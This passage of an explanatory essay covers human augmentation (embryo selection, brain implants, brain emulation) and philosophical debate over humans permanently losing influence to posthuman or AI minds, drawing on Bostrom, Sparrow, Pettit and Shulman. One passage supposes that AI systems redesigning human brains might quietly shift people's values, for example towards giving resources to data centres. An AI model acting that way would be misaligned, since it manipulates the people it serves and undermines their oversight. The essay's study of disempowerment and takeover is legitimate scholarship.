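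The effect on a whole population could matter more. About 1,350 people in a region of a million have an IQ above 145. If every child gained 3 points and the spread stayed the same, that number would rise to about 2,550. With Shulman and Bostrom's 11.5 points, it would rise to nearly 13,000. More people in the region could then train to read grid plans, though all of them would still be within the present human range.

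Augmented children would also take a long time to grow up. A child conceived in 2026 could first vote in about 2045, and anything that doubled every year would grow more than 250,000-fold in the 18 years before that.

*Iterated embryo selection* describes a way to speed this up. A laboratory would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and repeat the process. Several generations of selection would then take a fraction of one childhood, and intelligence might rise by several standard deviations. The main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. Even if that worked, only the babies born from the last round would be more intelligent, not the adults already alive.

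Parents can already buy the simple version, polygenic embryo selection. Live Science (2026) names Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus as sellers. Professional societies have warned that the technique is not ready for clinics, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, expects its use to spread anyway because parents want the traits it selects for, and suggests that governments consider banning it.

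### Connecting brains to computers

A brain-computer interface turns signals from the brain into commands for a machine. Unlike embryo selection, it could help adults. So far its main users have been people with paralysis, some of whom have used it to regain abilities that most people have.

Researchers often measure cursor control by asking the user to click on one highlighted square in a grid. The rate in bits per second is

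log₂(N − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / seconds,

where N is the number of squares. In 2024 the company Neuralink reported that its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, had reached 8 bits a second. On a grid of 35 by 35 squares, that is about 47 correct clicks a minute with no mistakes.

In 2025, Nicholas Card and colleagues reported on a man with motor neurone disease who had used a speech implant at home for nearly two years. As he tried to say each word, a computer turned the implant's signals into text. He averaged 56 words a minute, and in formal tests the computer got more than 99% of the words right. At the five bits per word used earlier for a typist, that is 4.7 bits a second, compared with 12.5 for ordinary conversation at about 150 words a minute.

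These rates are close to the 10 bits a second that Zheng and Meister estimated for deliberate human behaviour in general. If they are right, the main limit on better implants will soon be how fast users can decide what to say. Suppose a councillor spends 38 hours reading and thinking about a grid plan, and two hours writing her objections. An implant that wrote them down instantly would save her 5% of the time but would not improve them. A faster channel into the brain might not help much either, because her eyes already take in far more information than she can consciously use.

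An implant could instead improve thinking itself. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded patterns of activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for memory, while epilepsy patients successfully remembered things. When they stimulated the same region with similar patterns, the patients' scores on memory tests rose by more than a third. The experiment was small, many such patients have poor memories to begin with, and nobody's memory went beyond the human range. But it does show that interfaces need not be limited to output.

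Some people hope to connect the brain to an AI system that does the hard thinking. If a councillor asks such a system about a plan and the answer appears in her mind instead of on a screen, she gets its advice more conveniently, but she still has to decide whether to trust it. That may be harder if its suggestions feel like her own ideas.

### Copying a brain into a computer

Brain emulation would go much further. In the usual proposal, technicians preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. Software then traces every neuron and synapse to produce a wiring diagram. To run a mind, the emulation also needs the strength of each synapse, the behaviour of each type of neuron, the effects of hormones and other chemicals, and some way to learn. Finally, it needs a real or simulated body to supply sensations and carry out movements.

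By 2024 researchers had mapped the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a simple simulation, which correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, with recordings of activity in many of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. The map contains about 523 million synapses and takes up 1.6 petabytes. A human brain is more than a million times larger than that sample, so at the same rate a scan of it would fill about two billion one-terabyte drives.

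In 1986 biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons. From the worm to the fly, the size of the largest mapped brain doubled about every 4.3 years. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons, more than 19 doublings beyond the fly. At the same pace, it would be mapped around 2108, or around 2044 if the size doubled every year. These forecasts are unreliable because they rest on two data points, and mapping is only the first step. Forty years after the worm's diagram appeared, researchers still cannot use it to reproduce all of the worm's behaviour.

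Running the emulation might also take a lot of computing power. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take 10^18 operations a second if a simple model of firing neurons was enough, and 10^22 if the emulation had to reproduce the electrical activity within each cell. The higher figure would require 25,000 supercomputers like Fugaku, or 25 million to run the mind 1,000 times faster than a person. Carlsmith's lower estimates, of about 10^15, are for a system that can do what a brain does, not for one that copies a particular brain.

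An emulation running at normal speed would be an ordinary mind on unusual hardware. One running 1,000 times faster would count as a posthuman mind even if it was no wiser than the person it came from, because its speed alone would put it far beyond any present human.

It is less clear whether this would help that person. Slicing a brain destroys it, so the resident would have to believe that the emulation was really her and not a successor with her memories. If a scanner could leave her unharmed, she would still be at home with her old brain while her copy negotiated with the planners. The copy would start with all her wishes, which would make it a better agent for her than most. But after one week it would have lived through 19 years that she had not, and might no longer want what she wanted.

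AI systems might invent the technologies for augmenting people much sooner than people would. In that case, the gap would open before augmentation was available, and people would be asking more capable AI systems to redesign their brains. They could test afterwards whether they had become more intelligent, but it would be harder to find out whether the procedure had also changed their values, for example by making them more willing to give resources to data centres.

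### People who decline or cannot pay

Suppose an enhancement costs £50,000 and raises a person's earnings by £10,000 a year. Anyone who can borrow the money at low interest can repay it in a little over five years. Someone who can't get a loan falls behind, and so may their children. The council could solve this by paying for everyone's enhancement, as it does for schools.

Subsidies do nothing for people who refuse enhancement, and there are serious reasons to refuse it. According to Blackford's *Destiny and Desire* (2021), the philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement, to levels within or close to what people can now reach, but rejects radical enhancement far beyond them. Agar thinks that people who fully understood radical enhancement would prefer to stay much as they are. Blackford is more sympathetic to it but points out that it would change the values people later use to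 judge it. For example, a resident who enhanced herself to protect the valley where she grew up might then stop caring about it.

Blackford recalls an argument for augmentation that Jonathan Glover made in 1984. Glover suggested that human intelligence may have a limit, and that descendants who could understand more of the universe might be grateful to the generation that raised that limit.

### Would enhanced people have a higher moral status?

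In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that all human beings share an essential quality, which he called Factor X, that entitles each of them to a higher moral status than the rest of nature. He feared that if some people altered that quality through enhancement, others might lose the equal dignity on which liberal democracy depends.

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) replied that moral status is not a fixed quantity to be shared out. Western societies extended full status to men without property, to women and to people who were not white, and those who already had it did not lose it. Bostrom thought they could extend it to posthumans too.

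Agar's later argument is harder to answer because it does not depend on anyone being prejudiced. Most people think a person has a higher moral status than a mouse, and many accept experiments on mice that save human lives. In a 2013 paper, Agar argued that there may be a status above that of persons, even if persons cannot say what it would consist of. Beings who had it might be morally entitled to sacrifice ordinary people in an emergency. The people they sacrificed would get nothing in return, so he concluded that creating them would be wrong.

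Allen Buchanan, another philosopher, rejects the comparison with mice. He thinks basic rights depend on a threshold. Anyone who can act for reasons and answer to others for what they do is a person, and being better at these things does not make someone more of a person. A judge reasons about responsibility better than most plumbers, but almost nobody thinks a surgeon may take a plumber's organs to save a judge. If Buchanan is right, the planners would have no stronger claim to life or liberty than the residents, however much more capable they were.

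A familiar difficulty for the threshold view is that babies cannot yet be held accountable, but most people think they have full moral status. Agar can also ask why there should be only one threshold. Buchanan's best answer is that nobody has described a second one, but beings below a threshold may be unable to describe it, just as a mouse could not have described the first. Even if all persons have equal moral status, this would protect humans only if posthuman minds recognised it and acted on it.

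Bostrom thought laws could protect unenhanced people from enhanced ones. Societies already protect weak people from strong ones without requiring everyone to have equal abilities. The tallest 90% of the population could in principle band together and enslave the shortest 10%, but they don't. He expected a continuum of people with different enhancements rather than two hostile species. This is plausible for embryo selection, since a gain of a few IQ points would leave a large overlap in ability between the enhanced and the unenhanced. It is less plausible for brain emulations that run 1,000 times faster than people, because nobody would be in between. Bostrom treated beings who could take over the planet as a separate case, and thought their creators would first have to make sure they were humane.

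### Equal status without equal influence

Moral status does not determine influence over resources. A six-year-old has the same moral status as her parents but almost no influence over the electricity grid, while a power company has a great deal of influence over the grid and, on most views, no moral status of its own. Buchanan and Bostrom could therefore be right about moral status even if the residents lost their say over resources.

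Suppose 1% of the residents are enhanced and everyone has one vote. Only the enhanced can draw up a workable grid plan. Out of 100 possible plans, they present the two they like best, and the other 99% of voters choose between them. Nobody has violated anyone's rights, and the votes have equal weight, but the majority cannot get any of the other 98 plans.

Formal rights could shrink as well. Daniel Wikler asked in a 2009 essay whether civil liberties presuppose roughly equal mental ability. The law lets nearly all adults sign contracts and manage their own money because nearly all of them can do it well enough. But the ability they need depends on how complicated a society makes its contracts and its money. If an enhanced majority made ordinary life so complicated that everyone else kept losing their savings, it could sincerely regard them as moral equals and still appoint guardians for them,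 giving the reasons people now give for looking after children's property.

Buchanan recognised a related danger, that when people design their economies and institutions around certain abilities, they shut out anyone who lacks them. A person who cannot read has the same rights as her neighbours but struggles to use them in a society that relies on written forms. A region could protect its unaugmented residents by keeping contracts, ballots and public hearings simple and slow enough for them, though this would somewhat disadvantage everyone else.

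Suppose the council's policy costs each augmented resident £10 a year and is worth £200 a year to each unaugmented one. If 100,000 of the million residents are unaugmented, they gain £20 million in total and the others lose £9 million. If only 10,000 are unaugmented, they gain £2 million and the others lose £9.9 million. The council could then no longer justify the policy by adding up costs and benefits, and the 10,000 would have to argue that they were entitled to it as equals.

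## When losing influence would be a catastrophe

Suppose those 10,000 residents lose the argument, and eventually no unaugmented person has any say over the grid. According to the sixth premise, the loss would be permanent and bad. How bad it would be depends partly on what happened to people afterwards, and there are four broad possibilities:

1. People keep most of their influence after all.
2. They lose it, and posthuman minds treat them well.
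3. They lose it, and posthuman minds neglect them.
4. They die out.

Most people would call the fourth outcome a catastrophe and the first a success, but the best-known definition of existential catastrophe guarantees neither verdict.

### Existential catastrophe

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defined an existential risk as one that could bring "Earth-originating intelligent life" to an early end, or permanently ruin most of its chances of developing in a desirable way. He used "humanity" for all such life, because he saw no reason to think that what we value is limited to one biological species. By this definition, posthuman minds that people created would be part of humanity, and humanity would not be extinct if the last person died while AI systems went on to build a flourishing civilisation.

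The definition also covers what Bostrom called flawed realization, in which humanity reaches the most advanced technology feasible but achieves only a small part of the possible value, and nobody can fix this later. For example, machines without consciousness might run a very rich world with nobody there to enjoy it.

By this definition, how posthuman minds treat people does little by itself to determine whether the outcome is a catastrophe. Most of the possible value might still come about if they neglected eight billion people but filled the galaxy with flourishing digital minds, while giving every person a palace and wasting everything else would be a catastrophe. People could also cause a catastrophe while fully in control. Bostrom imagined a reliable genie that grants humanity any future it asks for, and warned that people might choose badly. He thought that permanently ruling out any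 transformation of human nature might itself be a catastrophe, so a world government could cause one by banning augmentation forever.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He included irreversible dystopias, even one that people had wanted. Neglect would therefore count if it destroyed that potential, and a comfortable life under posthuman rule might count too.

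An older test gives more weight to people's own hopes. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) described a harm as "terminal" if it kills its victims or irreversibly cripples their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to. His examples for a single person include death and a lifetime prison sentence. Having a warm house but no influence might be terminal in this sense for a resident who had hoped to help govern her region, but not for a neighbour who never cared about politics.

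Philosophers also disagree about when a catastrophe happens. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether the definition should depend on how things turn out or on the prospects at the time, and whether it should refer to lost expected value or lost potential. Suppose people irrevocably hand control to planners who have a 50% chance of creating a wonderful future and a 50% chance of wasting it. If the definition depends on results, nobody can yet say whether a catastrophe has happened. If it depends on expected value, the handover may be the catastrophe, since it could halve that value. If it depends on potential, meaning the best outcome still possible, people have lost none yet because the wonderful future can still happen.

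### Permanent disempowerment

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe distinct from human extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilisation. By its definition, surviving people must have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have permanently lost any realistic way to restore it. The loss must also be extensive enough to curtail humanity's future potential, and whether it is that extensive is partly a value judgement.

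The four outcomes compare as follows:

| Outcome | Bostrom's 2013 definition | Sienicki and Sienicki |
|---|---|---|
| People keep influence | A catastrophe only if they destroy or waste the future | A catastrophe only if civilisation collapses irreversibly |
| They lose it and live well | Depends on the value of the future as a whole | A catastrophe if the loss is permanent and extensive enough |
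| They lose it and suffer neglect | Depends on the value of the future as a whole | A catastrophe if the loss is permanent and extensive enough |
| They die out | Not a catastrophe if posthuman minds flourish | A catastrophe |

The disagreement in the last row is smaller than it looks. Sienicki and Sienicki assume that the extinction of *Homo sapiens* would also end humanity's prospects, and they accept that anyone who thinks successors could carry on those prospects would have to classify the extinction differently.

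On this account of influence, people need to be able in practice, through suitable institutions, to shape a system's important goals, challenge its decisions and change the arrangements under which it operates. They don't have to supervise every action or understand every part of the system. Residents who could not understand a page of the grid plan would still have meaningful influence if they could tell the planners to put homes first, get a decision reversed on appeal and hire different planners. The second premise of the pessimistic argument could therefore be true while the sixth was false.

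Sienicki and Sienicki also separate how much influence people have at a given time from the probability that they will avoid losing it permanently. People in a region under emergency rule may have almost no influence today but an excellent chance of getting it back. Measuring only present influence would make them seem worse off than people in a region with an active elected council, even though that council may be about to sign an irrevocable contract that puts its people at greater risk of permanent loss.

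Suppose people's share of influence can be measured and starts at 90%. In one future it falls to 5% for 20 years and then recovers fully. In another it falls to 30% and stays there. Over 1,000 years, people's average share is about 88% in the first future and 30% in the second, although the first loss looks much worse while it lasts.

A loss can also be permanent without any single event making it so. If people have a 5% chance each year of regaining their influence, they will almost certainly regain it eventually. If the chance starts at 20% but halves every year, because skills fade and fewer people remember how things worked before, they have only about a 35% chance of ever regaining it, even though their chance in the first year is higher. A long wait doesn't prove that a loss is permanent, and Sienicki and Sienicki insist that anyone who claims it is must explain why every realistic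 route back would stay closed.

### The case that benefit is enough

Many people might gladly accept the second outcome. Forethought suggests that advanced AI could greatly extend healthy life and give everyone "a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy". A resident whose vote had never affected her electricity supply might trade her vote for excellent health and a house by the sea.

People already make similar exchanges. Millions have moved for better-paid work to countries where they cannot vote, including the Gulf monarchies. This is evidence that many people value income more than political influence. It is weaker evidence about posthuman rule, because most migrants can reverse their loss by going home, where they may still be citizens. The effect of the exchange also depends on how many people make it. One resident who gives up her vote changes nothing, but if all million do so,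 nobody can dismiss the council.

Some people have welcomed the prospect of dependence. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, said that people want to be "the family pet" and have someone take care of them all the time. He was echoing Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who said in 1970 that computers might keep us as pets if we were lucky.

### A kind master is still a master

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) rejects that prospect even if the owner is perfectly kind. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom as non-domination. According to Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the stronger party to respect the interests of those affected, as they themselves judge them.

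An unchecked capacity to interfere in someone's life is enough to dominate them, even if no one uses it. Pettit compares a dominated person to a horse whose rider lets it wander where it likes but could pull the reins at any time. A democratic government interferes in people's lives, for example by taxing them, but it need not dominate them, because citizens can contest its decisions and remove it if it won't listen.

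Sparrow argues that people would have no such check on a superintelligence. Even if it consulted them before every decision and did as they asked, they would still depend on its willingness to continue. He concludes that "the pets of kind owners are still pets" and that the value of freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

Non-domination is a stricter standard than effective influence. Suppose the planners always give homes whatever share the residents would choose on reflection. The residents then have effective influence, since the allocation would change if their considered wishes did. But the planners would still dominate the residents if they could stop doing this and nobody could make them start again.

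In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) objects that Sparrow's argument would also apply to a perfectly good god. Such a god could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow it. Anyone who accepts every step of the argument should therefore hope that no god exists. Someone who would welcome a god has to reject a step, perhaps the claim that we should never want anything to dominate us. Luck also notes that Pettit wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain a state free of domination.

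The comparison will not trouble people who are happy to hope that there is no god. For others, it suggests that some loss of freedom may be acceptable when the ruler's goodness is beyond doubt. The god in Luck's example meets that condition by definition and also knows everything, but the residents would have to judge the planners on incomplete evidence.

Pettit's definition is also not enough to support Sparrow's claim that the result would be disastrous. A resident can agree that the planners dominate her and still prefer her new life, just as an employee may stay in a well-paid job under a boss who could fire him on a whim. Pettit's theory explains what she has lost, but she might reasonably care more about her health.

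### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Whatever theory of freedom is right, people have a practical reason to keep influence. Posthuman minds might be wrong about what is good for people, and people without influence could not correct them. Sparrow raises this problem for an AI system with permanently friendly motives. Such a system would not turn against people, but its fixed idea of their interests might gradually diverge from their own.

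Suppose the planners start with a perfect picture of what the residents care about, and each year 1% of what is still accurate goes out of date. After a century, 37% of the picture is accurate. If the residents can correct it completely every ten years, its accuracy never falls below about 90%. The planners might notice the changes by themselves, and they might understand the residents better than the residents understand themselves. But if they respond to every change, the residents still have effective influence. Lasting good treatment may therefore be hard to separate from influence.

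Bostrom makes the related argument that humanity as a whole may be deeply confused about what is valuable, so the ability to recognise value and steer towards it is worth preserving and improving. This supports keeping options open, but it does not show that unaugmented humans should choose among them. Bostrom wanted a future humanity with far greater intelligence and better judgement than ours, which could include posthuman minds.

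### What digital minds might be owed

Some posthuman minds might have lives that can go well or badly, though the argument so far has treated them only as rulers or servants. If some do, people would have to consider what they owe these minds, which could be most of the world's resources.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, call a being a super-beneficiary if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The idea comes from philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more from any sacrifice than others lose by it. Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much well-being as possible. Shulman and Bostrom argue that such beings may really come to exist.

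In their example of how this could happen, the energy that sustains one person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, so the choice is between one month of human life and 120 months of digital life. Digital minds might also think much faster, and so fit more experience into each year, or feel pleasures stronger than any a human brain can produce. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution gave people more intense pains than pleasures because an animal can lose its whole future in a few moments in a fire but can't gain nearly as much from a single meal. Designers of digital minds would not have to copy this imbalance.

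Even ordinary ideas of fairness could leave people with very little. Suppose the region shares £10 billion a year equally among its million residents, so that each receives £10,000. If 99 million digital minds move in and count as equals, each share falls to £100. That might be plenty for a digital mind, but a person would starve on it. The digital minds would also have 99% of the votes. To avoid this, the region would have to limit the copying of digital minds or treat them and people unequally.

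Shulman and Bostrom think some limits might be fair, because people would probably accept the same limits if they could copy themselves. For example, a creator might have to pay a deposit large enough to support each copy, or share one vote with all the copies.

### Objections to counting claims this way

The argument from numbers differs from the argument about remarkable individuals. The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticizes the paper for conflating them. Ten digital minds with ordinary lives may together gain more from a given amount of energy than one person would, even though none of them is a super-beneficiary. Someone who thinks that small benefits to many should not outweigh a grave loss to one could still give the energy to a person who would die without it. This reasoning fails if each digital mind would also die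 without its share.

Others deny that we have any duty to create such minds. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On that view, we do nothing wrong by not creating super-beneficiaries, and we may have a duty not to create them if they would harm existing people. Shulman and Bostrom answer that a strict version of the view would also give us no reason to protect future generations from climate change, and that it doesn't settle what we owe digital minds once they exist.

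People might instead claim a right to favour their own kind, as states favour their citizens over poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar claims to justify racial oppression. They add that a digital mind which had worked beside us for years might have a better claim to belong to our community than a stranger on another continent.

We also don't know whether digital minds would have experiences at all. Shulman and Bostrom assume that suitably designed ones could. If they are wrong about a particular kind, giving it the world's resources might waste almost all of them. A digital mind might also deserve resources, such as enough energy for a long and happy life, without deserving the power to decide how people live.

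### The case for compromise

Shulman and Bostrom consider three policies for dividing resources: everything goes to people, everything goes to super-beneficiaries, or super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and people get 0.01%. For someone who wants the greatest total well-being, the third policy is about 99.99% as good as the second. For people, it might be more than 90% as good as having everything, because digital minds could make the world so rich that 0.01% of it would be an enormous fortune. Shulman and Bostrom favour the third policy partly because nobody can be sure which moral theory is right.

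Simply maximising total well-being would leave people nothing, since super-beneficiaries would always get more well-being from the same resources. People would get something under a rule that gives less weight to further gains the better off a group already is. Suppose digital minds are 10,000 times as efficient as people at turning resources into well-being, and the value of each group's well-being rises with its square root. The best division then gives people 1 part in 10,001, or about 0.01%. If the value rises with the logarithm instead, the best division is half each. People's share therefore depends heavily on the choice of curve and on the decision to treat people as a group.

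The harder problem is keeping the bargain once people are a tiny minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it. They admit that designing minds to consent to our privileges may be wrong, just as it might be wrong to engineer a child's genes for obedience. But a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, and Shulman and Bostrom think it reasonable to choose ones with better consequences.

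### If people kept only the Earth

Suppose posthuman minds take 99.99% of the resources accessible in space and guarantee people the Earth. Bostrom's lower estimates of what the future could hold give a sense of the sizes involved:

| Resources | Years of biological human life they could support |
|---|---|
| The Earth, with a billion people for a billion years | 10^18 |
| 0.01% of the accessible universe | 10^30 |
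| All of the accessible universe | 10^34 |

People alive today would lose almost nothing they now have. They would keep their homes and could still use far more energy than they do. Forethought calculates that capturing the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would provide 100 times the energy people use now. But people would lose the option of expanding into space. The 0.01% of space that the posthuman minds leave unclaimed could support a trillion times as much human life as the Earth, so it would matter a great deal whether people could use it.

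Most of the people who might have lived in space would never exist. On Narveson's view, this harms nobody. Someone who wants the greatest total well-being would consider it an immense loss, unless the posthuman minds used the same resources for lives at least as good. Those minds might do much better, since Bostrom estimates that the accessible universe could support at least 10^54 years of emulated human life, or 10^20 times the figure for biological life. By Bostrom's definition, the division would then not be a catastrophe, but it would be if the minds in space had no experiences, even if everyone on Earth lived happily.

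Whether people would have lost influence depends on how we measure it. They could still decide how to divide the region's 1,000 megawatts between homes and data centres, and they have never controlled other galaxies. They might therefore have as much influence as they do now, even if their share of all influence fell almost to zero. By Pettit's standard, the posthuman minds would dominate them, because nobody could stop those minds from taking the Earth as well.

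Posthuman minds would at least give up little by keeping the promise. According to Forethought, solar farms in space could capture over a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so leaving that sunlight alone would mean giving up less than a billionth of the supply. But the promise would have to last a very long time. If they had a 0.1% chance of breaking it each year, it would have about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. It would have an even chance of lasting the billion years in Bostrom's estimate only if the yearly risk were about one in 1.4 billion.
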